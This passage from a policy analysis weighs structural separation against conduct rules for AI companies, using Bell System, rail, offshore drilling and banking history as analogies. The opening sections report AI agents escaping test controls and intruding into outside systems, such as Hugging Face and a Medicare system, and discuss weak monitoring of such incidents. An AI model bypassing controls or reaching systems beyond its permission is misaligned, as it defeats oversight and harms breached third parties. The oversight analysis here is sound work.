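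OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (also reported in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations. In a report on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls and said it was adding more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

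Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be much higher if the court counted misled customers instead. Bonta also seeks the profits from the alleged violations and binding orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably matter more to the company than the fines. A judge who granted such orders would have to supervise them, as the judge in the Microsoft case did.

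### Weak rules, weak monitoring or a double role

SB 53's reporting rule is weak. OpenAI could have obeyed the law without reporting the attack on Hugging Face to the state. California's legislators could close this gap by extending the reporting duty to any intrusion into someone else's computers, including during tests. This would not require any change in ownership or oversight.

Most of the delay before victims knew came from weak monitoring. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, Anthropic took seven months to find its oldest intrusion, and a classifier gap lasted eleven months. A higher fine for late reports does little about an incident the company hasn't noticed, so the law would have to require developers to look, for example by searching their test transcripts every week. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that this is feasible, although it used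 Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, so a regulator would also want to know how often those systems miss something.

It is harder to show that a failure happened because a developer both built and judged its model. OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia, which looks bad, but its staff may have spent some of that time confirming what had happened. Anthropic's redactions may have been meant only to keep information from competitors. Outside testers also made mistakes. An outside partner built the tests in which Claude reached the internet by accident, and a government institute ran the test in which it was deliberately given access. Handing all testing to independent assessors would not have prevented either incident.

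Outside review seems to help with finding and reporting problems. Preparing files for METR led Anthropic to discover its fourth intrusion before METR had read them. An independent assessment of all of OpenAI's incidents, including the 50 or more it has not published, would be a good test of how much the double role matters. OpenAI's judgment would look fairly trustworthy if the 27 public cases turned out to be the serious ones, but if some of the worst were unpublished, there would be a strong case for letting someone else decide what to publish.

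## What each approach did to innovation

Opponents of breakups often warn that splitting a company will ruin its research. The Bell System is the best test of this claim, because the US government imposed a conduct rule on it in 1956 and broke it up in 1984. It also had a major research arm, Bell Labs, whose scientists had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

### Free patents in 1956

In 1949 the government sued AT&T for monopolizing telephone equipment. AT&T's local telephone companies bought all their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, and the government wanted to separate the two. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a split, and the 1956 consent decree left AT&T intact. Instead, AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and stay out of every business except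 telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors used the patents by counting citations, since a new patent has to cite the older ones it builds on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents that had the same publication year, technical field and number of earlier citations. Other companies cited the two groups about equally often until 1954, when AT&T proposed settling the lawsuit by accepting a duty to license all its patents. Over the first five years of free licensing, citations to the Bell patents were 17 percent higher than expected from the comparison group. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, but those from large, old companies rose by only about 6 percent, perhaps because these companies had found it easier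 to negotiate licenses before the decree.

There was no such increase in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. An inventor could now use Bell's patents to design a better telephone, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. More than half the patents were mainly useful in other industries, such as electronics, where Bell had no products to protect. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry to get started. In the later journal article of the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

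This is mixed evidence for conduct rules. Free licensing helped other inventors, but only in markets that the decree kept AT&T out of, and that ban was a structural rule. The equivalent for AI might be a law requiring Nimbus to share its training methods with other developers. Developers with their own machines would benefit, but those who rented machines from Nimbus could still be the last to get access.

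### The breakup in 1984

The breakup led the Bell companies to buy more of their equipment from other manufacturers. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technical fields in which Bell had regularly taken out patents with similar fields in which it had not. From 1982, when AT&T agreed to the split, until 1990, American inventors filed about 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted, or roughly 1,065 extra patents a year. The margin of error on the percentage is wide (7 to 31 percent). The whole net increase came from companies other than Bell, mostly ones that already held patents, whereas young and small companies had benefited most after the 1956 consent decree.

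Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent compared with a hypothetical Bell built from the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. But Bell did not produce fewer of its most heavily cited patents, and by one estimate it produced about 16 more of them a year. Including IBM complicates the comparison a little, because the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, which may have given IBM new reasons to invent.

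Watzinger and Schnitzer think Bell had been holding back inventions that threatened its existing business. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, for example, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if their conversations could be recorded. A company without a telephone network would not have had that reason to hide it.

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, since many are useless and companies facing new competitors may patent more without inventing more. But research spending at other telecommunications companies also rose, from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent in 1983. Software patents and new rules for data services also arrived shortly before the breakup, but the estimated increase in patents only falls to 16 percent when software and data patents are left out.

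The effect of the breakup is harder to separate from that of the conduct rules that came with it, such as the local companies' equal-access duty, so the 19 percent is an estimate for both together. Eight years is also a short time to judge damage to basic research, which can take decades to pay off. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase in oil-related patents, about 15 percent, after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. That makes the Bell result less likely to be a fluke, though refining oil in 1911 had little in common with training a frontier model.

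In a later article, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T*, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023) expect a breakup to help if competitors are ready to enter once the dominant company can no longer shut them out. In AI, some competitors without their own clouds, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have already entered, so a split would probably spur less invention than in 1984, when Bell had been making about four-fifths of the country's telephone equipment. A split could still help smaller developers that can't get enough chips.

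### Separate subsidiaries for data services

The FCC tried a milder form of separation in a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. The first ended in 1971 with the separate-subsidiary rule for data processing. The rule had little effect on AT&T, because the 1956 decree already kept it out of that business.

The FCC's second inquiry produced final rules in 1980 that combined structural separation with a conduct rule. AT&T would have to sell "enhanced" services, roughly anything beyond basic transmission, through a separate subsidiary. Telephone companies that owned lines had to offer basic transmission to every provider of enhanced services on the same terms.

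In the third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC adopted a new framework for AT&T and the regional Bell companies that, by the FCC's own description, replaced the requirement for separate subsidiaries with conduct safeguards. An appeals court later threw out the first three orders, partly because the FCC had not sufficiently justified the change, and the FCC had to reexamine the question.

Many scholars credit these proceedings with helping the internet grow. Early data services reached their customers over telephone lines, so a telephone company that favored its own data service could have crippled competing ones. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the FCC certainly contributed to the internet's success.

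Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”*, thinks the Computer Inquiries get too much credit. Other FCC decisions in the 1960s and 1970s had already made telephone companies let customers attach their own equipment, connect private networks, and share or resell lines, so the data industry was growing well before the 1980 rules. Blevins thinks the threat of new competitors was the most important reason telephone companies improved their networks. If he is right, some of the credit usually given to separation should go to conduct rules and to the decisions that let competitors in.

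Separation also kept some useful services off the market. In the late 1970s AT&T proposed to offer voice messaging, which stores callers' messages in the telephone network so that customers don't need an answering machine. The FCC first delayed its decision, then refused to let the Bell companies run the service as an integrated part of their networks. By the time it relented in 1986, the breakup settlement prohibited the service. The court lifted that ban in 1988, and the service became available about ten years later than it might have.

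Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated what customers had missed. Using prices and subscriptions in 18 states from 1991 to 1994, he found that a 1 percent price increase reduced subscriptions by about 1.6 percent, which suggests that many customers would have paid considerably more than they did. By his estimate, the total difference between what customers would have paid and what they did pay was $1.27 billion a year by 1994.

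The figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of $0.61 billion, and it depends on how customers would react to prices far above any that the companies charged. If we ignore the effect of customers' incomes, Hausman's formula gives them a gain of about $1.65 for every dollar they spent. If the 1.6 percent were 2.1 percent, which is within one standard error, the gain would be about 90 cents. The service would probably have had fewer customers and higher costs in 1980 than in 1994, so ten years of delay probably cost less than ten times $1.27 billion. Hausman's conclusion that the delay cost consumers billions of dollars is still plausible.

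These two histories are compatible. The rules protected companies that needed the telephone network to reach their customers, but they also delayed voicemail, which the network's owners were well placed to run. The internet is worth far more than voicemail, but nobody has shown how much of the internet's growth depended on separate subsidiaries, so we can't calculate the rules' net effect by subtracting Hausman's figure from their benefits.

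### When common ownership helps

Voice messaging is an example of a general problem. A company can sometimes do things more cheaply or better when it owns two stages of production. Economists often start with prices. Suppose Nimbus needs $20 of computing power a month to serve each customer of its model. It would have 100,000 customers if the model were free, and it loses 1,000 for each dollar it adds to the monthly price. Nimbus earns the most by charging $60, which gives it 40,000 customers and a profit of $1.6 million a month (40,000 × $40).

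If the government splits Nimbus and the developer has nowhere else to get computing power, the cloud company earns most by charging the developer $60 for the $20 worth of computing. The developer then earns most by charging its customers $80. Only 20,000 people subscribe, and the two companies together make $1.2 million. Customers pay more and the owners earn less because each company adds a markup without considering how much its markup reduces the other's sales.

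Double markups are a real problem, but they can be avoided. If several clouds compete for the developer's business, they push the price of computing down toward $20, and the developer goes back to charging its customers $60. The cloud company could also sell computing at cost and charge a fixed monthly fee, since the fee would not affect the developer's best price. A split would therefore do the most harm where one cloud had no real competitors, but that is also where Nimbus would have the most power to mistreat other developers if it stayed whole.

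Joint design is harder to replace with a contract. A frontier model trains on tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and slow connections leave expensive chips idle. If chip designers know what the next model will look like, they can choose each chip's memory and the speed of the links between chips to suit it. Data center engineers can plan the cabling, power and cooling around the same training run, and the model's designers can choose a structure that keeps the chips busy. Google can do all of this inside one company because it designs its own AI chips and trains Gemini on them.

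Separate companies could share the same plans, but a developer might not want to tell a supplier what it intends to build in three years if the supplier also works for its competitors. The supplier might also hesitate to design a chip around one customer who could leave. These are good reasons to expect some loss from a split, but how much is very unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the frontier on mostly rented machines, despite Google's integrated design. But both have had close partnerships with their cloud providers, and a strict separation law might ban parts of those partnerships too.

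Bell Labs faced a similar risk in 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that its researchers could have become less productive without input from the engineers who ran the local networks. Their results suggest that any such loss was smaller than the gain from other companies' inventions. AI might be different, because a data center's physical design probably matters more to a training run than the details of a local telephone exchange did to transistor research.

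However, an integrated company also has a motive to give competitors worse access, which can reduce innovation even before the company acts on it. If a developer expects Nimbus to delay its training runs once the developer becomes a threat, it has less reason to spend $500 million on a better model, and its investors have less reason to lend it the money.

The strength of that motive depends partly on how the government regulates prices. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that regulators kept local telephone rates low, which may have given Bell a reason to shut out competitors in equipment and long-distance service, where it could earn more. An unregulated cloud company can charge more for computing power when chips are scarce, so it has less need to profit through its own model. If a conduct rule capped its cloud prices, it could have more reason to favor its own model in ways that are harder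 to see, such as giving it priority in the queue. A government that wants to cap prices therefore has a stronger case for also requiring separation.

### A model of AI developers and deployers

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes several of these effects in a mathematical model of the AI industry in which a developer merges with a deployer, such as a business that sells a coding assistant.

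The model has two periods. In the first, a single developer charges the deployer a fee for each unit of use and decides how open to make its AI model, for example whether to publish the weights and technical details. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the AI model, and more effort makes a better product that people use more. In the second period, another developer arrives, and the deployer can switch to it.

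Openness makes the first developer's AI model easier to adapt, but some of the published knowledge also makes the newcomer's model easier to adapt. The first developer keeps an advantage because the deployer gains experience with its model and needs less effort to adapt the next version. Whether a merger helps depends on how strong this learning effect is.

In the merged company, the deployer no longer pays a fee, so it keeps all the revenue from a better product and puts in more effort. But Xu and colleagues assume that the deployer has to use its owner's AI model in both periods, even if the newcomer's is cheaper to adapt.

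In one of their numerical examples, the deployer earns $5 per unit of use, and the developer can charge the deployer either $2.50 or $0.50 of that. The table applies their formulas to two cases, one where experience with an AI model doesn't help at all and one where it helps a lot. Quality is in the economic model's own units, and the last column shows what users gain.

| Does experience help? | Ownership | Quality, period 1 | Quality, period 2 | Users' total gain |
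|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Separate | 3.1 | 14.1 | 104 |
| No | Merged | 6.3 | 6.3 | 39 |
| A lot | Separate | 5.1 | 12.9 | 96 |
| A lot | Merged | 6.3 | 16.0 | 148 |

*Product quality and users' gains with separate and merged companies.*

When experience doesn't help, the separate developer has no good way to keep the deployer as a customer, so it charges the high fee while it can, and the deployer puts in little effort. In the second period the deployer switches to the newcomer, which charges the low fee and benefits from everything the first developer published, and quality rises to 14.1. The merged company does better at first, but then it is stuck with its own AI model and quality stays at 6.3.

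When experience helps a lot, the separate developer charges the low fee from the start because it wants the deployer to build up experience and stay. The deployer stays, so a merger takes away nothing the deployer would have used. The merger still removes the remaining fee, and the extra effort in the first period makes the second version cheaper to improve. Users gain about 50% more than they would with separate companies.

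Much of the harm in the first case depends on the assumption that a merged company can't use the newcomer's AI model. In an extension where the company can use that model for some of its work, the result is better than under full exclusivity. A government could therefore get part of the benefit of separation by banning exclusive deals while allowing the merger.

In the same model, a conduct rule could also backfire. If a law forces the first developer to be fully open, the developer can no longer keep the deployer in the second period, so it has no reason to charge the low fee in the first. When the learning effect is very strong, the harm from the higher fee can outweigh the benefit of openness. In this numerical example, that happens only near the top of the range the analysis covers.

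Xu and colleagues hold the basic capability of the AI models fixed, so their results are about how well businesses adapt those models and provide little evidence about research at the frontier. Their model also leaves out computing power. It is more relevant to Jayapal's plan to keep AI companies out of sectors such as retail and banking than to her proposed split between infrastructure and AI systems.

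### The argument for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics, a nonprofit research center, argued in comments to the US Justice Department that governments should be slow to intervene in AI markets. Its main example is ChatGPT. Regulators had expected Google and Meta to dominate AI because they held so much user data, but OpenAI, which had no search engine or social network, overtook them. In April 2023, ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard.

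ICLE concludes that the large technology companies are among the most important competitors to the leading AI start-ups. Government action that discourages them from launching AI products or investing in start-ups could therefore protect OpenAI from competition. ICLE also points to open models, which let a new company build on someone else's expensive training. It thinks regulators don't yet know which products compete with one another and could easily mistake a company's lead in one product for lasting market power.

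The figures are old, but later events partly support the argument. Google replaced Bard with Gemini and became a much stronger competitor. If a law in 2023 had made Google choose between its cloud and its models, OpenAI might have had less competition, although a separate company might have developed Gemini as well.

The argument is weaker on computing power. OpenAI could succeed without Google's data, but it needed a huge number of chips to train its models, and it got access to them through Microsoft. Its success shows that a start-up can beat the big technology companies with the backing of one of them, but not whether it could do so without such a partner. ICLE's argument is therefore more convincing against hasty bans on partnerships than on whether cloud companies should be able to favor their own models.

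### Is slower innovation bad?

The studies of Bell treat more invention as better, which is reasonable for telephones. That assumption is harder to apply to frontier AI, because the same improvement can make a model both more useful and more dangerous. A better method for finding software flaws would add the same amount to a patent count whether hospitals or criminals used it.

One answer is that slower innovation is a drawback, even when a rule is meant to improve safety. It would delay medical research and tools for defending computer systems. Safety researchers also need capable models, because some failures may not appear in weaker ones. And if only careful developers slow down, less careful ones may catch up. On this view, a delay to a frontier model is like the delay to voice messaging, except that the lost benefits could be far larger.

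The other answer is that slower innovation is partly the aim. Testers need time to work out what a new model can do, and legislators need time to respond. If models improve faster than anyone can learn to control them, a year's delay could be worth a great deal. For this reason, the SAFE AI draft would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve.

Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion a year in benefits, and a rule delays it by six months, at a cost of $5 billion. If the model could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by more than half a percentage point ($5 billion ÷ $1 trillion). Nobody can measure such a small change reliably, so reasonable people can agree on the benefits and still disagree about the rule. The delay may not reduce the risk at all if the developer spends the six months waiting in a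 queue and nobody tests the model.

A government that fears dangerous models has some reason to prefer conduct rules, because it can require approval before release and let harmless products through. Separation affects harmless and dangerous products alike. It might slow frontier development by making joint design harder, or speed it up by giving more developers fair access to chips and adding to the competitive pressure that worries safety advocates. Invention in the affected fields sped up after the Bell breakup, which counts against splitting AI companies as a way to slow progress.

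## What happened to safety when operating roles were split

Governments have rarely split up an industry and measured whether it had more accidents afterward. Britain's railways are the best case because the government separated track from trains in the 1990s and had decades of earlier accident records for comparison. Offshore drilling and banking have no such records, but investigators and economists have studied what happened when companies divided the work or kept it together.

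### Track and trains

Until 1994 British Rail, a state-owned company, ran Britain's trains and looked after the track. The government then privatized the railway in pieces. Railtrack took over the track and signals and hired contractors to maintain them. Other companies bought the trains and leased them to the train operators.

On October 17, 2000, an express train derailed near Hatfield, north of London, at about 115 miles an hour. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. A cracked rail had broken into pieces under the train. The rail was already known to be in poor condition, and according to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), the railway should have replaced it or slowed the trains.

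The final official report, in 2006, blamed Balfour Beatty, the maintenance contractor, for failing to manage the inspection and repair of the rail, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty. Railtrack had handed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors, which made it hard for its own staff to check their work. One Railtrack manager, whose job description required excellent knowledge of engineering safety, told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety."

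The investigation board's recommendations indicate what was going wrong between the companies. Railtrack needed direct access to basic facts, such as the number of defects in its own track, and a way to keep this data when a maintenance contract changed hands. It also had to be able to send contractors urgent safety information without first amending a contract. The board wanted clear rules on who had to impose a speed limit on damaged track, and a review of the contracts for incentives that discouraged good maintenance.

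In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, the engineer Roger Kemp thinks the inquiry should have looked further back. Whether a rail cracks in this way depends on the steel, the shape of the wheels, the stiffness of the suspension, the power of the locomotive and the grease on the curves. British Rail's chairman was responsible for all of these, and its departments shared a research center. After privatization, no single company was responsible for how these factors interacted. For instance, it was unclear whether Railtrack or the train operators had to keep the curves greased, and after the crash it emerged that many of the greasing devices did not work.

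Kemp had been engineering director of the company that designed the locomotive, so he has some reason to blame the system more than the train. But he also gives evidence against blaming the split. British Rail had never mentioned this kind of cracking in its specifications for new trains, and airlines are very safe even though separate companies run the aircraft, the airports and air traffic control.

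The inquiry described a failure between Railtrack and its own contractor, both of which worked on the track. A company that also owned the trains could have hired the same contractor and supervised it just as badly. Hatfield is therefore stronger evidence against careless outsourcing than against separating track from trains, though Kemp's point about wheels and rails does apply to the separation.

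### Why the crash and the statistics disagree

*Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) compared the privatized railway's safety record with British Rail's. Accidents per mile had been falling since 1967, by about 5 percent a year for fatal train crashes. Evans extended these trends beyond 1994 to estimate how many accidents British Rail would have had if it had continued to run the same amount of traffic.

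| Type of accident | Expected on British Rail's trend | Actual | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Deaths in those accidents | 39.6 | 59 | 28.9 |
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a worker struck by a train | 319 | 209 | 26 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | 11.4 |
| All significant train accidents, most of them not fatal | 1,146 | 915 | 55 |

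*British rail accidents in the nine or ten years after privatization. The last row includes urban metros.*

Every type of accident was less common than expected. In two rows the gap is more than four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths in train crashes were higher than expected because 31 people died in a single collision, at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. Evans sees no reason to think privatization made that collision more severe. He concludes there is no evidence that privatization made the railway less safe, but doesn't claim that it made the railway safer.

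The journalist Christian Wolmar argued from detailed accounts of Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield that neither crash would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts in the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) that this is plausible. But British Rail might have had other crashes instead. Suppose privatization caused Hatfield and prevented two other derailments. Investigators would write hundreds of pages about Hatfield and nothing about the other two, because nobody would know about them. Studying one crash after another will therefore tend to make any reorganization look dangerous.

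The statistics have weaknesses too. Fatal train crashes are so rare that Evans expected only about 11 in ten years. The standard error was 5.0, so privatization could have caused several more crashes without his comparison detecting them. Without privatization, British Rail might also have improved faster than its old trend. And accident counts can stay low while hidden damage builds up, since a rail may crack for a long time before it breaks. Hazell reports in the magazine Rail Engineer that broken rails fell from 952 in 2000 to 68 in 2021/22, after Hatfield had led to major changes in track management. The track was evidently in much worse condition in 2000 than it needed to be, even though accident rates were below the old trend.

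Privatization may have created dangerous gaps between companies while other changes made the railway safer overall. One of those changes was more regulation. The government's Railway Inspectorate grew from between 30 and 40 staff in the 1980s to about 200 by 2006, when a new accident investigation body had another 45. The OECD report finds it plausible that the restructuring caused most of this increase, because there were more companies to regulate and far more documents to check. It also suggests that the government may have been too slow to hire. Separation may well make safety more expensive to regulate, even if it saves money on regulating competition.

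Evans got a similar result for Japan, which privatized its national railway in 1987, but Japan did not separate track from trains the way Britain did. Good studies of other industries are scarce. A review described in the OECD report started with more than 13,000 papers on privatization and health or safety, of which 11 were usable.

Track and trains are a fairly close match for a cloud and the models that run on it, since one company supplies expensive infrastructure and others depend on it. But a train's safety depends on the rail under it at every moment, whereas many of the dangers of an AI model come from how its developer trained it. The larger difference is that Evans had 27 years of consistent records before privatization, and nobody has anything similar for frontier AI. If a catastrophe might happen once in fifty years, a regulator can't tell whether a split has helped by counting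 catastrophes. It would have to count smaller events, such as agents escaping from tests, and those counts can rise just because companies have become more willing to report them.

### Three companies on one well

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and led to an enormous spill. Three companies had divided the main work. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig and did the drilling, and Halliburton did the cementing, which is meant to seal the well (Snow 2011, *Panel*). BP had hired the other two companies, and no law required the work to be divided this way.

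President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill a month later. In January 2011 it concluded that the underlying cause was management failure at all three companies. Better management "would almost certainly have prevented the blowout" by helping people to identify the risks they faced and tell one another about them, according to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011).

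Individual companies already had some of the missing information. Four months before the blowout, Transocean had narrowly avoided a similar accident on a rig in the North Sea, but the lessons never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. In February, Halliburton's laboratory had test results suggesting that the cement mixture would be unstable. It sent them to BP in March without pointing out the problem, and nobody at BP seems to have asked about it. The Fiscal Times reported that a consulting firm had warned BP in 2007 that Halliburton's technicians had little experience evaluating data and that BP needed to communicate better with Halliburton.

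Poor communication was only part of the problem. KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame For BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011) reports that William Reilly, one of the commission's chairs, said the companies' decisions had saved time and money but made a blowout more likely. A single company under the same pressure might have taken the same shortcuts. The president of the oil industry's main trade association called the accident an exception in a region where companies had drilled more than 42,000 wells. That figure doesn't show whether splitting the work affected safety, because it doesn't separate wells on which one company did most of the work from wells that several companies shared.

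A later federal investigation put most of the blame on BP but also found serious failings by both contractors, according to PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* (2011). Holding the operator responsible for the whole well makes sense because the operator chooses the contractors and is the only company that can collect what each of them knows.

Macondo is most like a case where an AI developer hires other companies to build its tests or run its machines. That arrangement has already failed on a small scale, when an outside partner's mistake gave Claude internet access in the Anthropic tests. Macondo is less like independent assessment, since Halliburton was helping BP finish the well and had no duty to tell a regulator whether BP was drilling safely.

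### Splitting a regulator and putting it back together

The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling, but it also leased areas of the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from them. An inspector who stopped a company from drilling was therefore holding up the agency's other work. The Interior Department dissolved the agency in 2010, for much the same reason that Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Among its successors, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety.

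In July 2026 the department put these two bureaus back together. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order creating a single Marine Minerals Administration. Democrats and environmentalists objected that this reversed a key reform. The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger by citing better coordination and less duplication. The office that approves a drilling plan and the office that inspects the rig do need to share information, so separating them creates a version of the Macondo problem inside the government.

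But according to the order, the two bureaus' offices were already in the same places, so they could probably have shared information without merging. The order also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which is close to the conflict of interest that the split was meant to remove. Neither side has shown how the split affected the number of accidents. A government can easily undo a separation of this kind, so Congress would need to write the separation of an AI safety regulator into law if it wanted the separation to outlast the next administration.

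### Banks that sold their borrowers' bonds

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, on which Jayapal's charter framework draws, separated commercial banking from investment banking after a wave of bank failures. Commercial banks take deposits and make loans. Investment banks help companies raise money by underwriting their bonds and shares, which means buying them and reselling them to the public.

One argument for the split was that a bank that both made loans and helped companies sell securities had a conflict of interest. Suppose a bank has lent $10 million to a company that it now knows is in trouble. It could help the company sell $10 million of bonds to the public and use the money to repay the loan. If the company then collapsed, the investors would bear the loss instead of the bank.

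*Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) tested whether commercial banks had sold investors poor securities to protect their own loans. If they had, the securities they underwrote before the act should have performed worse than those underwritten by investment banks, which had no loans to protect. The paper found no evidence of this. Investors seem to have known about the conflict and allowed for it, which pushed commercial banks to underwrite high-quality securities.

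In a follow-up, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1995), Kroszner and Rajan found that banks could get higher prices for the securities they sold if they kept underwriting at a distance from lending, because buyers trusted them more. Investors therefore cared about the conflict, but banks could reduce it by reorganizing, without a change of owner. Kroszner and Rajan thought that regulators might reasonably require such internal barriers, but that the market might lead banks to adopt them anyway.

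This is good evidence that a conflict of interest does not always lead to harm. However, the banks were restrained by buyers who knew which bank was selling, could refuse to buy, and would find out within a few years whether the bonds were good. An AI company's business customers could put similar pressure on it over ordinary reliability, and might pay more for a model that outsiders had tested. But if criminals use the model to attack a hospital, the patients have not bought anything from the developer, so it loses no sales to them by testing too little.

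The act's effect on bank safety is harder to judge. Weiher's *The Rise and Fall of Glass-Steagall* points out that the same law created federal deposit insurance and restricted the interest banks could pay on deposits, so nobody can credit the following decades of stability to the split alone. Litan's *Reuniting Investment and Commercial Banking* reported in the 1980s that most economists who had studied the act thought it was not needed to prevent excessive risk.

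The separation also weakened long before Congress repealed it. Santos's *Securities Units of Banking Conglomerates* reports that companies on both sides mostly avoided the act's gray areas for about 30 years, then began moving into each other's business in the 1960s. Litan describes lawyers making "virtually a cottage industry" of finding loopholes. In 1987 the Federal Reserve began letting bank affiliates earn up to 5 percent of their revenue from underwriting that the act barred banks from doing, and by the end of 1996 it had raised the limit to 25 percent. Congress repealed the ban on common ownership in 1999.

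When the financial crisis came less than a decade later, many people blamed the repeal. McDonald (2016) argues that critics were too quick to do so, and notes that both main American parties promised in 2016 to bring Glass-Steagall back. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the most important failures, were investment banks of a kind that the original act allowed. Citigroup, which combined commercial and investment banking, also needed a rescue, but the crisis did not depend on combining them.

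### Britain's ring-fence

After the financial crisis, Britain chose a milder separation for a different purpose: to make investment banking losses less likely to reach retail depositors. Since 2019 its largest banking groups have had to keep ordinary retail banking apart from investment banking, though the same parent can own both. Linklaters' *HM Treasury set out plans to ease ring-fencing rules for banks* gives the threshold as £35 billion of retail deposits, which covers Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK.

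In May 2026, HM Treasury published *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, its review of this ring-fence with the Bank of England. The review finds that ring-fencing still supports financial stability but could be more flexible. None of the five groups has failed since 2019, so the ring-fence's protection has not yet been tested.

The UK government is now loosening the ring-fence. PwC's *HMT sets out Ring-Fencing Review findings* (2026) describes plans to let ring-fenced banks offer businesses more products, partly through a "New Growth Allowance," and to let the two sides of a banking group share more of their operations. The government hopes the reforms will increase lending by £80 billion (Davidson, *Treasury To Boost Lending With Ring-Fence Reforms*, 2026). The Treasury consulted on the detailed rules from July to September 8.

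One proposal would let ring-fenced banks lend to some financial companies outside the fence. FStech's *UK Treasury waters down post-2008 ringfencing regulations* reports that the Treasury, in its own document, associates such links with a greater risk of trouble spreading. Each exception may be sensible by itself, but a single weak connection can let a failure spread past the barrier.

An AI company could use a ring-fence too. Suppose Nimbus stores hospital records in the same data centers where it tests new models. A regulator could require separate machines, passwords and staff for the two, so that an agent that escaped from a test couldn't reach the hospitals' files. The hospitals could also keep running if Nimbus's model business went bankrupt. No one would have to sell anything. But Nimbus would save money by sharing engineers and security systems across the barrier, and would probably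 soon ask permission to do so, as the banks have.

### Making handovers safer

Splitting a role from the rest of a company can remove a reason to hide bad news, but it also adds a handover where the news can get lost. Suppose Nimbus's staff notice 100 serious problems with a model in a year. If its own safety team reports to managers who want to launch, perhaps 70 of those problems reach the regulator. An independent assessor might pass on 90 percent of the problems it learns of. If staff tell the assessor about 85, the regulator hears of about 77, and the split has helped. If they tell it about only 70, the regulator hears of 63. In this example, the split makes things worse if the assessor learns of fewer than about 78 problems.

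Britain's railways made several changes that reduced such losses. At first Railtrack approved the safety plans of the train operators, who were also its customers. By 2000 this seemed inappropriate for a commercial company, and the Railway Inspectorate took over approving the plans. In 2003 the industry set up the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an independent body funded by its members, to maintain common safety standards and help the companies agree on matters that affect both track and trains. That year Network Rail, the company that replaced Railtrack, also decided to take routine track maintenance back from contractors. According to Kemp, Network Rail replaced and ground rails more intensively than Railtrack or British Rail ever had, which took much more public money.

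Since 2005 a separate government body has investigated rail accidents without assigning blame. Companies that share a job have a reason to blame someone else. After a train derailment killed seven people at Potters Bar in 2002, the maintenance contractor Jarvis suggested sabotage, which a later inquiry judged "highly unlikely," the trade magazine Building reported. An AI investigator with similar powers could collect records from the developer, the cloud company and the assessor after an incident, and pass what it learned to their competitors. Transocean's near miss in the North Sea shows why that would be useful even when nobody gets hurt.

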